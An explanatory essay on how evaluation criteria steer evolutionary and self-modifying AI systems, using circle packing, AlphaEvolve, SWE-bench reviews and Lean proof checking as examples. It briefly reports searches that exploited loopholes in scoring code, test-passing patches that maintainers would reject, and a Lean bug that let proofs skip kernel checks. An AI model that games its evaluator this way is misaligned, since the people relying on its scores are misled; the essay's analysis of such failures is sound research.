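# Specifying evaluation criteria for evolutionary and self-modifying systems, and when human selection is still needed

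## How a system improves by selection, and what the criterion does

An evolutionary system improves something by producing variants of it, evaluating them, keeping the better ones and making new variants from those. It can work on an antenna, a picture, a timetable or a computer program, and some recent systems work on their own code. The process doesn't require anyone to know in advance how to build a good result, but a person or a program must judge the variants in every round by some standard, called the criterion. Without one, the system has no basis for choosing which variants to keep.

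Selection of this kind is much older than computing. Eiben and Smith note in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* that people have selectively bred plants and animals for about twice as long as they have used wheels, most of that time without knowing how traits pass from parent to offspring. Computer scientists borrowed the idea almost as soon as they had computers. In many of the newest systems, a large language model writes the variants, usually as programs.

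The designers of an evolutionary algorithm define fitness before the run starts, and their definition determines what survives. In nature, nobody sets the criterion, and biologists work out fitness afterwards from which organisms survived and reproduced. The textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* says that an algorithm's evaluation function "defines what improvement means", so a system with a badly chosen function will still improve by that function's measure.

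### The loop, run twice

Two jobs serve as examples. The first is to place a given number of circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size but may not overlap or extend outside the square. The second is to design a logo for a bakery.

Both begin with a first attempt, which can be poor. For 26 circles, *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reproduces a typical starting program. The program puts one large circle in the centre of a square, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in an outer ring (which accounts for only 25 of the 26). It limits each radius to the distance from the circle's centre to the nearest edge of the square. If the radii of any two circles add up to more than the distance between their centres, it shrinks both by the same factor. For example, two circles of radius 0.2 with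 centres 0.3 apart both shrink to 0.15. For logos, *Interactive Logo Drawing System* (Yamada and Onisawa, 2005) proposes a system that stores each logo as a string of values, like genes on a chromosome, for the sizes, positions and colours of its parts. Such a system can generate its first batch of logos at random.

The system then produces variants. The traditional methods are mutation, a small random change to one parent, and recombination, which mixes the values of two. A mutated bakery logo might have its ear of wheat slightly further left. A language model can make larger and less random changes. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 the best packing program so far, a scoreboard of results and the last 12 ideas with their outcomes, and had it write a complete replacement program each time. One of the model's ideas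 was to start the circles in a hexagonal lattice, like a honeycomb.

Then something has to evaluate each variant, and here the two jobs part ways. For circles, the whole criterion fits in a few lines. If circle *i* has its centre at (x_i, y_i) and radius r_i, then it lies inside the square when

r_i ≤ x_i ≤ 1 − r_i and r_i ≤ y_i ≤ 1 − r_i,

and circles *i* and *j* do not overlap when

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)².

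If a packing passes, its score is the sum of its radii. A computer can check all 4,950 pairs among 100 circles for overlap in well under a second. Sander's checker shares no code with the packing programs, allows no overlap, however tiny, and recomputes the sum of the radii.

The logo has no such formula, so the system shows the user a batch of logos to rate or pick from. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, describe the usual arrangement as a panel of candidates, such as three rows of four, from which the user chooses the parents of the next generation. They recommend it where ideas of what is good, meaningful or strange are too broad to encode as a function.

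The remaining steps are similar in both systems. In Sander's run, a new program replaced the champion if its total score over twelve test cases was higher. Otherwise, the script discarded it. Of the model's fourteen attempts, eight replaced the champion, five failed to beat it and one contained no usable code. In the logo system, the user's favourites become parents and the system discards the rest. Both loops repeat until the score stops rising, the money runs out or the user is satisfied.

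Sander's run cost $27.72 in model fees and beat ten records in Packomania, a long-standing database of circle packings, by 2.4% to 5.4%. However, the starting program had already beaten all ten before the model wrote anything. The loop itself raised the total from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1%, with nearly all of the gain in the first five rounds. That gain is modest, but it is indisputably an improvement by the stated criterion. Separate teams can also compare their results numerically, which two people who have each bred a logo cannot do. For 26 circles, *SeaEvo* (2026) takes as its target the 2.635 achieved by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding agent, and the best program in *Escher-Loop* (2026) reached 2.6352.

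Apart from the material, only the evaluation step differs. More generally, according to Eiben and Smith, just two components of an evolutionary algorithm depend on the problem: the way a stored description turns into a candidate solution, and the fitness function. The selection machinery uses only the fitness values, so the loop will run on almost any criterion. For example, a designer could have a program breed logos for maximum colour contrast, and it would do so quite efficiently.

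### The terms

Six terms describe what goes on in the evaluating step.

| Term | Meaning | Packing circles | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the people running the system want, whether or not the criterion captures it | The largest possible sum of radii | A logo that suits the bakery and that customers remember |
| Criterion | The standard by which variants are ranked or accepted | No overlap, nothing outside the square, then the larger sum wins | Whatever the user responds to, mostly unwritten |
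| Evaluator | Whatever applies the criterion to a variant | The checking program | The user |
| Fitness function | An evaluator written as a formula or program that gives each variant a number | The checks and the sum of the radii | None |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity used in place of the intended goal | None needed | None so far; clicks on an advertisement would be one |
| Human selection | A person, and not a program, decides which variants survive | No | Yes |

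The criterion is easy to confuse with the evaluator, which applies it. A person with a calculator and a checking program could both apply the packing criterion, and they would be different evaluators for the same criterion. A program that accepted overlaps of a millionth would apply it slightly wrongly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "evaluator" in a similarly broad sense, covering test suites, trained models and human raters. A fitness function is one kind of evaluator, and a proof checker, which accepts or rejects a proof without grading it, is another.

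Whether a criterion is a proxy depends on what people want from it. The sum of the radii is the intended goal for Packomania, because the puzzle is to maximize that sum. But a workshop that cuts discs from a square metal sheet and wants to waste as little metal as possible needs to maximize the discs' total area, which grows with the square of each radius. Two discs with radii 0.3 and 0.1 use more of the sheet than two with radius 0.22, yet their radii add up to less (0.40 against 0.44). For the workshop, the same sum is only a proxy, and selecting by it would favor the wrong pair in this case.

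Human selection also differs from human checking, because it requires a person's verdict to direct the search. Packomania accepted Sander's packings after the run, but no person decided during the run which program would survive. Chen and colleagues call arrangements of this kind, where a program generates the signal and people audit the outcome, "human-on-the-loop", and find that most of the work they survey falls into this category.

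### Improving the output and changing the system

The circle-packing run improved the packing program but didn't change the system that produced it. The language model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and the script that ran the loop stayed the same. A self-modifying system applies the same loop to itself. The variants are versions of the system with changes to its code, weights or procedures, and it keeps the changes that score well. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code.

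Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, draw the line formally. They describe an AI agent at time *t* as a pair,

A_t = (θ_t, Σ_t),

where θ stands for the weights of the model and Σ for the scaffold around it: prompts, memory, tools and control code. While it works the agent also has a passing state X, which includes things like its plan for the current task, and which it typically drops when the task ends. For Ren and colleagues, self-improvement means a lasting change to θ or Σ that the agent's own activity has brought about. An agent that rereads a draft and corrects a mistake has changed its output and its passing state. If it rewrites the instructions it will follow on every later draft, it has changed itself.

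A self-modifying system does not necessarily change its criterion, since an agent can rewrite all of its own code and still be evaluated with the same test suite. The central distinction in Chen and colleagues' survey is between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they survey are about the bounded kind.

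### Turing's experimenter

Alan Turing described a loop of this sort in 1950 in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the paper that introduced the imitation game, now called the Turing test. Near the end, he proposed a way to build a machine that could do well in the game. Instead of trying to build an adult mind directly, the experimenter would build a "child machine", a fairly simple mechanism that could learn, and then educate it. Turing did not expect the first one to be good. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse.

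Turing drew three parallels with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to its structure correspond to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" corresponds to natural selection. In present-day terms, the experimenter's judgment is human selection. The child machine is not self-modifying, because the experimenter changes its structure.

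Turing hoped that the process would be faster than evolution, partly because an organism has to live and breed before its advantage shows, whereas an intelligent experimenter may spot a poor variant early. He thought it equally important that the experimenter need not wait for lucky mutations, since someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a fix. Turing's experimenter therefore both proposes the variants and judges them. In Sander's run, a language model proposed the variants and a checking program judged them.

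Turing's scheme works as long as the experimenter can look at every machine. That seems reasonable for a handful of child machines, but most searches are far larger. People get tired, and Woolley and Stanley cite 10 to 20 generations as the typical length of a session with a human selector. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures from panels of 15, that comes to between 150 and 300 pictures. Woolley and Stanley also had an algorithm try to re-create a skull that visitors had bred in 74 generations, and each of its 20 attempts ran for 30,000 generations. At that scale a person can perhaps look at the winners, but little else. All 20 attempts failed, so automatic evaluation doesn't guarantee success either.

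A score shows that one variant is worse than another, but one of the things it omits is why. Turing noted a similar limit in teaching by reward and punishment alone, where the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of a poem this way would be punished many times. A keep-or-discard verdict carries at most one bit of information, and choosing one picture out of 15 carries just under four. Turing proposed adding another channel, such as orders in a symbolic language. Sander's scoreboard and list of past ideas serve a similar purpose, so the lost information seems at least partly recoverable.

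An observer who can change their mind is harder to replace. Someone breeding a bakery logo may start out wanting a loaf, notice that one variant looks like a sunrise, and decide that a sunrise is better. Woolley and Stanley think a human selector's criteria are likely to shift like this during a run, and the chance to pursue such discoveries was the main motivation for their method. An ordinary fitness function stays as its author wrote it. It will also accept a useless variant that meets the criterion, even though a person might have rejected it at a glance.

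EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, produced variants of its own problem-solving rules but still needed a person to judge them, in a role close to that of Turing's experimenter. According to Ren and colleagues, its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. They take this assessment from a 1987 work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also co-wrote their survey.

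Turing allowed for a substitute for the teacher. A few pages after the child machine, he describes learning as a search for behaviour that will "satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)", but he does not discuss what the other criterion might be or where it would come from. Someone who can judge a result may not be able to state a criterion for it. *When are Evolutionary Algorithms Useful?*, a guide for the Watchmaker software, treats the two abilities as the same. It first requires only that people be able to recognise a good solution when they see one, then restates this as being able to formulate an effective fitness function. In the guide's own example, antennas for NASA satellites, the engineers have both abilities because they know exactly which characteristics a good antenna has. The bakery owner can recognise a good logo but may not be able to write down what makes it good.

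When can an experimenter encode their judgement so that a machine can apply it to variants no person will see? Once they have done that, what is left for people to do?

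## What a criterion needs before a machine can apply it

A machine can apply a criterion to candidates that no person will see if the criterion meets five conditions. The machine must be able to compute a score from the candidate alone, without human input. Each evaluation must take little enough time and computation to repeat thousands of times. The same candidate must get the same score every time. The score must rise whenever the candidate improves, and it must reflect improvements small enough for a search to find.

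Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for customers who want to use AlphaEvolve, includes most of these requirements. Google asks customers to choose a number to maximize before they write any evaluation code, and it excludes any problem where a person has to judge the solutions by hand. These rules are easier to understand in light of how AlphaEvolve and its predecessor, FunSearch, work.

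### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, searches among programs that build an object rather than among the objects themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the puzzle of connecting 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating any triangles or loops of four lines. A conventional search starts with a random network, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score (the number of lines, minus a penalty for forbidden shapes). FunSearch has a language model alter a short Python program that draws a network, then runs the program and scores the resulting network. The best network for this puzzle is very regular, so a short program can describe it. Many of the mediocre networks in which a conventional search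 gets stuck probably have no short description, so a search among programs may never encounter them.

FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines at most. It needed an evaluation that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and it went through millions of model outputs. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced two years later, can evolve files of hundreds of lines, evaluate a candidate for hours on many machines at once, and get by with thousands of outputs. The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change, and a function named "evaluate" that turns a solution into one or more numbers. The system then repeats five steps:

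1. It picks a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs and their scores.
3. A language model writes an edit, consisting of a block of code to find and a block to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database.

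Sander's circle-packing script kept only the best candidate so far. AlphaEvolve's database also keeps good programs of different kinds, in case one later leads to a better one. The selection seems to matter. When Novikov and colleagues switched it off and gave the model the same starting program every time, results got worse on both problems they tried.

If the score takes only a fraction of a second to compute, the language model becomes the bottleneck. Georgiev and colleagues therefore usually evolved programs that search for a good object, instead of programs that build one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One call to the model can then start a search through millions of candidates without a person looking at any of them.

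### Computing the score without a person

The score must depend only on the candidate and on materials the user fixes in advance, such as test data or a simulator. The bakery logo fails this requirement because the customer is the only evaluator. Mathematical problems can fail less obviously. Suppose someone wants to show that no arrangement of 26 circles can have radii that add up to more than 2.7. A program can check any arrangement instantly, but no single arrangement can establish a claim about all of them. AlphaEvolve finds examples and does not prove limits, so it could work on only one side of the question in many of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried.

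Google Cloud lists four ways to produce a score, and says that nearly all real uses rely on one of them or a combination:

- **Direct calculation.** The evaluator runs the candidate and applies a formula to the result.
- **Performance test.** The evaluator runs the candidate's code on the intended hardware and measures its speed or memory use. AlphaEvolve sped up a routine used in training Google's Gemini models by 23% on average this way.
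- **Simulation or another fixed stand-in.** The evaluator replays recorded conditions, or computes a reliable proxy for something that is expensive to measure.
- **Out-of-sample validation.** The evaluator trains a model on one set of data and scores it on data that the model has not seen.

If none of these yields a number, Google advises building a simulation or a stand-in first. For matters of taste, it suggests fitting a formula to an expert's choices between pairs of candidates, so the evaluator is learned.

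Direct calculation can be very short. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving local corrections for global constructions in combinatorics*, gives a complete evaluator for packing circles in a square with sides of length 1. Unlike in Sander's puzzle, the circles all have the same radius, and the aim is to make that radius as large as possible. A candidate is just a list of centres c_i = (x_i, y_i), and its score is

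r = min( min_i {x_i, 1 − x_i, y_i, 1 − y_i}, ½ · min_{i<j} ‖c_i − c_j‖ ).

The first part is the shortest distance from any centre to an edge of the square. The second is half the shortest distance between two centres, because two equal circles touch when their centres are two radii apart. The smaller of the two numbers is the largest radius that fits.

Suppose four circles have centres at (0.25, 0.25), (0.75, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.75). Every centre is 0.25 from the nearest edge, the closest centres are 0.5 apart, and the score is 0.25. If the last centre moves to (0.70, 0.75), it is only 0.45 from its neighbour on the left, so the score drops to half that distance, 0.225. If it moves to (0.80, 0.75) instead, it is 0.20 from the right-hand edge, so the score is 0.20. Even a shift of 0.001 from the original position would lower the score, by 0.0005 if the centre moved left or 0.001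 if it moved right.

### Cost

Bérczi's AlphaEvolve runs typically lasted 15 to 24 hours and produced more than 5,000 candidates. Google Cloud recommends keeping each evaluation to about 10 minutes or less. At 10 minutes each, 5,000 evaluations would take about 35 days on one machine, or one day on about 35 machines.

Many clear criteria take too long to measure. Google's scheduling system assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A bad assignment can fill a machine's memory while its processors sit idle, so scheduling rules are judged by how much capacity they waste. Testing 5,000 rules on live machines, one after another for a week each, would take 96 years. Novikov and colleagues instead used a simulator that replayed past workloads. They then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that had played no part in the search, and introduced it across all of Google's data centres.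 It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. The simulated scores were useful because they agreed with the measurements on live machines.

Another way to save computing time is an evaluation cascade, a series of tests of increasing difficulty. Every candidate takes the first test, and only those that do well go on to the next. Suppose the first test is a rough evaluation that takes 1 minute, a full evaluation takes 10 minutes, and one candidate in ten passes the rough test. Then 5,000 candidates need 5,000 minutes of rough tests and 5,000 minutes of full ones, or about 7 days of computing instead of the 35 it would take to evaluate every candidate fully. However, the cascade discards any candidate that does badly on the rough test but would have done well on the full one.

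### Repeatability

A program's measured running time varies with what else the computer is doing, whereas the circle-packing formula gives the same answer every time. Selection magnifies even small random errors in measurement. If measured times scatter around the true time with a standard deviation of 2%, the luckiest of 1,000 equally fast programs will look about 6.5% faster than it is. A search that keeps the best score will keep that program and breed from it, even though it is no faster than the others. Google Cloud recommends warming up the hardware and timing each candidate several times, and it asks for a score that never varies for the same candidate.

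### Rising with real improvement

If candidate *a* is better than candidate *b* for the intended goal, *a* must score higher than *b*. One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results came from a score that fails this condition for some users.

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that takes 49, and Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. The evaluator counted multiplications, so it scored the new method as better. But the method uses complex numbers, which have two parts, and multiplying two of them takes three ordinary multiplications. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis calculates that using the method on matrices of ordinary numbers takes between 50 and 144 ordinary multiplications, depending on how many of the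 48 steps involve complex numbers. The new method is an improvement for a mathematician who wants the smallest possible count, but it may be slower for an engineer who wants to multiply matrices of ordinary numbers quickly.

No proxy meets this condition perfectly, so designers settle for a score that agrees with the goal on the candidates the search is likely to produce. They can't always predict which candidates those will be.

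### Grading finely enough to climb

A search by small steps needs a score that improves when a step helps. One problem in Georgiev and colleagues' study is to arrange cylinders so that each one touches all the others. If the score is the number of cylinders that touch, a change that closes most of the gap between two cylinders doesn't improve it. The team instead used a score based on the distances between cylinders, and the search became faster and more successful.

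Even the circle-packing score has flat spots. It rises only when a change widens the tightest gap. With one centre at (0.70, 0.75) and the score at 0.225, moving the lower right centre from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.75, 0.28) and back doesn't change the score, because another pair of centres is closer together throughout.

Fine grading can conflict with correctness. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving a program that passes four out of five tests a score of 0.8. A score of "none" would make AlphaEvolve ignore the program, even though it may need only one small repair. Yet the company's guide to choosing a target recommends giving an incorrect program a failing score however fast it is, because otherwise the search may favor programs that game the metric. Both recommendations make sense, since a program that passes four out of five tests is a useful parent for later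 programs but not usable as a final product. One reasonable compromise is to let partial scores guide the search but require the final program to be fully correct.

### What happened on 67 problems

Mathematical constructions meet all five conditions unusually well. Georgiev and colleagues, a team that included Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, generally by a small amount, matched it in 36, and fell short in 8. Some of those 36 known solutions may already be the best possible, so a match isn't necessarily a failure.

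AlphaEvolve matched or beat the record on 59 out of 67 mathematics problems, but this success rate can't be assumed to hold for mathematics in general. The team mostly chose problems that it could restate as making some number as large or as small as possible. Among these, AlphaEvolve did best where the score was smooth enough to improve step by step and sometimes struggled where it wasn't. Georgiev and colleagues also judged it good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had the time to try, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

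AlphaEvolve's results depended on the prompt as well as the scoring. In one problem, it had to find small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. On a grid of *q* by *q* points, where *q* is the square of a prime number, its first attempts left out only on the order of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the same scoring, but added to the prompt that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible, which is a much larger saving when *q* is large. AlphaEvolve immediately started finding sets with savings of that order. The researchers also found that it always did much better when the person using it was an expert on the particular problem.

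Setting up a problem took a few hours at most on average. For one of the easier problems, the cheapest way to beat the published record cost a few dollars in model fees. That makes it practical to try a criterion, see what the search produces and write a better one. The team found the choice of evaluator critical, partly because some searches drifted towards trivial solutions and others exploited loopholes in the scoring code.

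Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes uses of the system in genomics, electricity grids, quantum computing and delivery logistics. AlphaEvolve helped to reduce errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%, by improving a model that corrects mistakes in DNA sequencing. It also raised the share of cases in which a model of power flow in a grid finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. These uses go against Davis's judgment in June 2025, when he saw no evidence that AlphaEvolve would be useful in any science outside mathematics. But he also called the range of problems it can address remarkably narrow, and it seems to have entered these fields by improving their software. The candidates were still programs, models or circuits that a computer could score. Novikov and colleagues put tasks that need manual experiments out of scope.

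### Easy to check, hard to find

All of these searches exploit the fact that a solution is easier to check than to find. A sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve and a minute to check. The difference is much larger for circle packings, where people may spend years looking for an arrangement that a program can check at once.

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed the "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument later that year. He wrote that ordinary programming automates what people can specify, while training by trial and reward automates what they can verify. Both wrote mainly about training models, but evolutionary search relies on automatic evaluation in much the same way.

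A criterion can be easy to check and still give a search no guidance. Suppose a combination lock has twelve digits, chosen at random. Checking a guess takes a second, needs no expertise and never gives a false answer. But a guess with eleven correct digits fails in the same way as a guess with none, so a search through the trillion combinations would need about half a trillion guesses on average, however it bred new guesses from old ones. If the lock clicked whenever a digit was right, checking would be just as easy, but 120 guesses would always be enough because the search could find each digit separately.

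The "verifier's law" therefore fails if "easy to verify" means only that checking is quick and reliable. Wei's fuller account avoids this problem because his list of what makes a task verifiable includes a continuous reward, which distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. The silent lock meets all of Karpathy's conditions, which are that the system can start over, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward.

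Most real tasks are not as hard as the lock. A language model has learned a lot of mathematics and code, so it may produce a correct answer without partial successes to guide it. People can also often add the missing signals of partial success. Bérczi did this for the problem of reconstructing a network of points and lines from a deck of cards. The deck has one card for each point, showing the network with that point and its lines removed, and the labels on every card are shuffled. The task is to write a program that rebuilds the original network from the deck. To check an answer, the evaluator makes a deck from the rebuilt network and compares it with the original deck.

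At the start of the search, exact matches between decks were too rare to guide it. Bérczi added partial credit for getting the right number of lines in total and the right number of lines at each point. The score for an answer was

S = w_deck · s_deck + w_deg · s_deg + w_E · s_E,

where s_deck is the share of cards that match, s_deg measures how well the numbers of lines at the points agree, s_E does the same for the total number of lines, and the w's are weights. A network can have all the right totals and still be the wrong network, so the two extra terms are proxies. Bérczi made w_deck large enough for an improvement in the matching of cards to outweigh anything that the other two terms could contribute. After about two days, AlphaEvolve had a program that correctly rebuilt all 1,420 test networks of the kind Bérczi tried first, even on the worst of five random relabellings of each.

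Adding partial credit in this way requires knowing which partial successes tend to lead to complete ones. If the person choosing them gets this wrong, the system's score can rise steadily as it moves toward the wrong result.

### Software, where tests cover part of the goal

Programming is largely well suited to automatic criteria when the goal is speed or low memory use, because a computer can run any program and test what it does. In everyday software work, developers also want code that their colleagues can read and maintain. Several groups have measured how much of what developers want goes untested.

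Most of the measurements concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests that fail before the repair and pass after it, and others that check whether anything else has broken. An AI system sees the problem description and the code, but not the tests, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The tests were meant to measure AI systems, but an evolutionary search could use similar tests to select patches.

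*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined 18 tasks from two other large projects, each of which had taken people between 20 minutes and 4 hours. An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that a project could not accept any of them without changes. Four of the 15 had passed all the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job properly. METR estimated that patches that passed the tests would need another 26 minutes of human work on average. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects in question.

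METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a patch, which means accepting it into the project.) Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reported the AI results relative to that figure, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

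Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged the patches than when tests did. Some rejections were for poor style, but others were for breaking other code or not solving the original problem, which the tests should have caught.

The 68% figure means that the maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. Some of this is probably due to the set-up, since the reviewers lacked their usual automatic checks and were looking at old problems. Still, a maintainer's verdict seems closer to the intended goal than a test suite's result, and less repeatable.

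The models had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR does not claim that AI systems are unable to satisfy maintainers. The acceptance rates are also out of date, since the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the omissions in the tests don't depend on the model, because a test that runs a function does not check whether its documentation is missing.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for no longer reporting results on the benchmark. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for example, required a function named "get_annotation",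 which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce parts of the original repairs or problem descriptions from memory. A higher score may therefore reflect better recall rather than better programming.

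METR found far fewer wrongful rejections than OpenAI did. When its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they would have accepted a patch for only 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. The flawed problems OpenAI found make up about 16% of the full 500. That share matters little when most models solve half of the benchmark or less, but a great deal when their scores approach 100%.

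Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, has tried to turn the maintainer's verdict into criteria a machine can apply. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks and, for each task, a rubric listing separately scored requirements (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some requirements are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse any patch that failed one. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other patch receives a weighted total. The evaluator uses ordinary tests where it can. It also checks that a patch leaves unrelated files alone, and that any new tests written by the AI fail on the old, broken code, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. A language model judges qualities such as readability.

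One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer had made this a blocker because, if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line of the warning would go to the new place.

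Claude Opus 4.8 was nevertheless the best of the models Cognition tested for the benchmark's release in June 2026. It scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, but only 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later edition, which also combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers to judge whether a patch is good enough to merge.

FrontierCode lets a machine apply more of the intended goal, but the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for the whole set. They had to do this work separately for each task, because the objection to the long warning doesn't help in judging the next patch. That may be worth it for a benchmark that many companies will reuse. For a single repair, it would be far quicker to have the maintainer read the patch.

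### Enzymes, and a comparison of domains

Automatic selection can use a physical measurement instead of a computer program to evaluate variants. In directed evolution, biologists copy the gene for an enzyme with random errors, put the copies into bacteria, and grow each variant in its own small well on a plastic plate. An instrument measures how well each variant does its job, often from a change of colour, and the best ones become the parents of the next round. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing the method. Because the enzyme's performance is measured directly, nobody has to predict it from the gene or judge individual variants.

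Cost limits the method more than it limits a search on a computer. A standard plate has 96 wells, so 5,000 variants fill 53 plates, and each measurement has some error. The main difficulty, though, is matching the measurement to the goal. Biologists in the field say "you get what you screen for". If the enzyme's intended target molecule is hard to measure, they may use a similar one that changes colour, and they can end up with an enzyme excellent at converting the substitute. If they want an enzyme that survives a hot wash, they have to heat the variants before measuring them, because otherwise nothing in the process favours heat resistance.

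The table compares several of the domains in this section and adds the bakery logo.

| Domain | Score without a person's verdict | Cheap enough for thousands | Repeatable | Rises with real improvement | Finely graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing equal circles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some flat spots |
| Making a program faster | Yes | Usually | Only with repeated timing | Yes, if the output stays correct and the test inputs are typical | Yes |
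| Data-centre scheduling | Yes | In a simulator, but not on live machines | In a simulator | As far as the simulator matches reality | Yes |
| Opening a silent combination lock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only at the final step | No |
| Repairing software, judged by tests | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since tests miss readability and some errors | By the share of tests passed |
| Repairing software, judged by maintainers | No | No | Only roughly | Mostly | Yes, if they estimate how far a patch is from acceptable |
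| Directed evolution of enzymes | Yes, from an instrument | Thousands, at some expense | With measurement error | Only for the property that the screen measures | Usually |
| Designing a bakery logo | No | No | No, since tastes shift during a session | Yes, while the owner is the judge | Coarsely |

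## Mathematical proof, where checking is exact and meaning is not

The tests for a software patch cover only part of what its maintainers want. Mathematical proof looks like a better case for automatic evaluation, because a program can check all of a proof. The systems in this section use Lean, a programming language in which people and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. A proof passes or fails, and the result is the same every time. An evaluator like this, which accepts only what meets a formally stated condition, is usually called a verifier.

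### What Lean certifies

When the kernel accepts a proof, it certifies that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. These normally include three standard axioms and must not include "sorry", a keyword that lets an author leave a gap in a proof to fill later. People can rely on the result without understanding the proof or even reading it.

Lean reports where a proof goes wrong as well as whether it passes. A pass-or-fail verdict alone would guide a search no better than the silent combination lock does. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a large collection of mathematical statements in Lean, hosted by Google DeepMind, and includes a test on 100 of them. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% when it had to write each proof in one go, and 68% when it could run Lean and revise its work.

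AlphaProof Nexus, an evolutionary system, adds AI raters as a second source of guidance. According to *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the system keeps a population of unfinished proofs, and the raters help it select the promising ones. A bad rater can waste computing time, but it can't get a false proof accepted, because the kernel still has to check the finished proof.

The software around the kernel can have faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof appear to succeed without ordinary checking by the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and there is now a stricter program for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

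No such repair can make the kernel check whether a formal statement is the one its author had in mind. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, illustrate this with Fermat's Last Theorem. For any natural number n greater than 2, the theorem rules out natural numbers a, b and c such that

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

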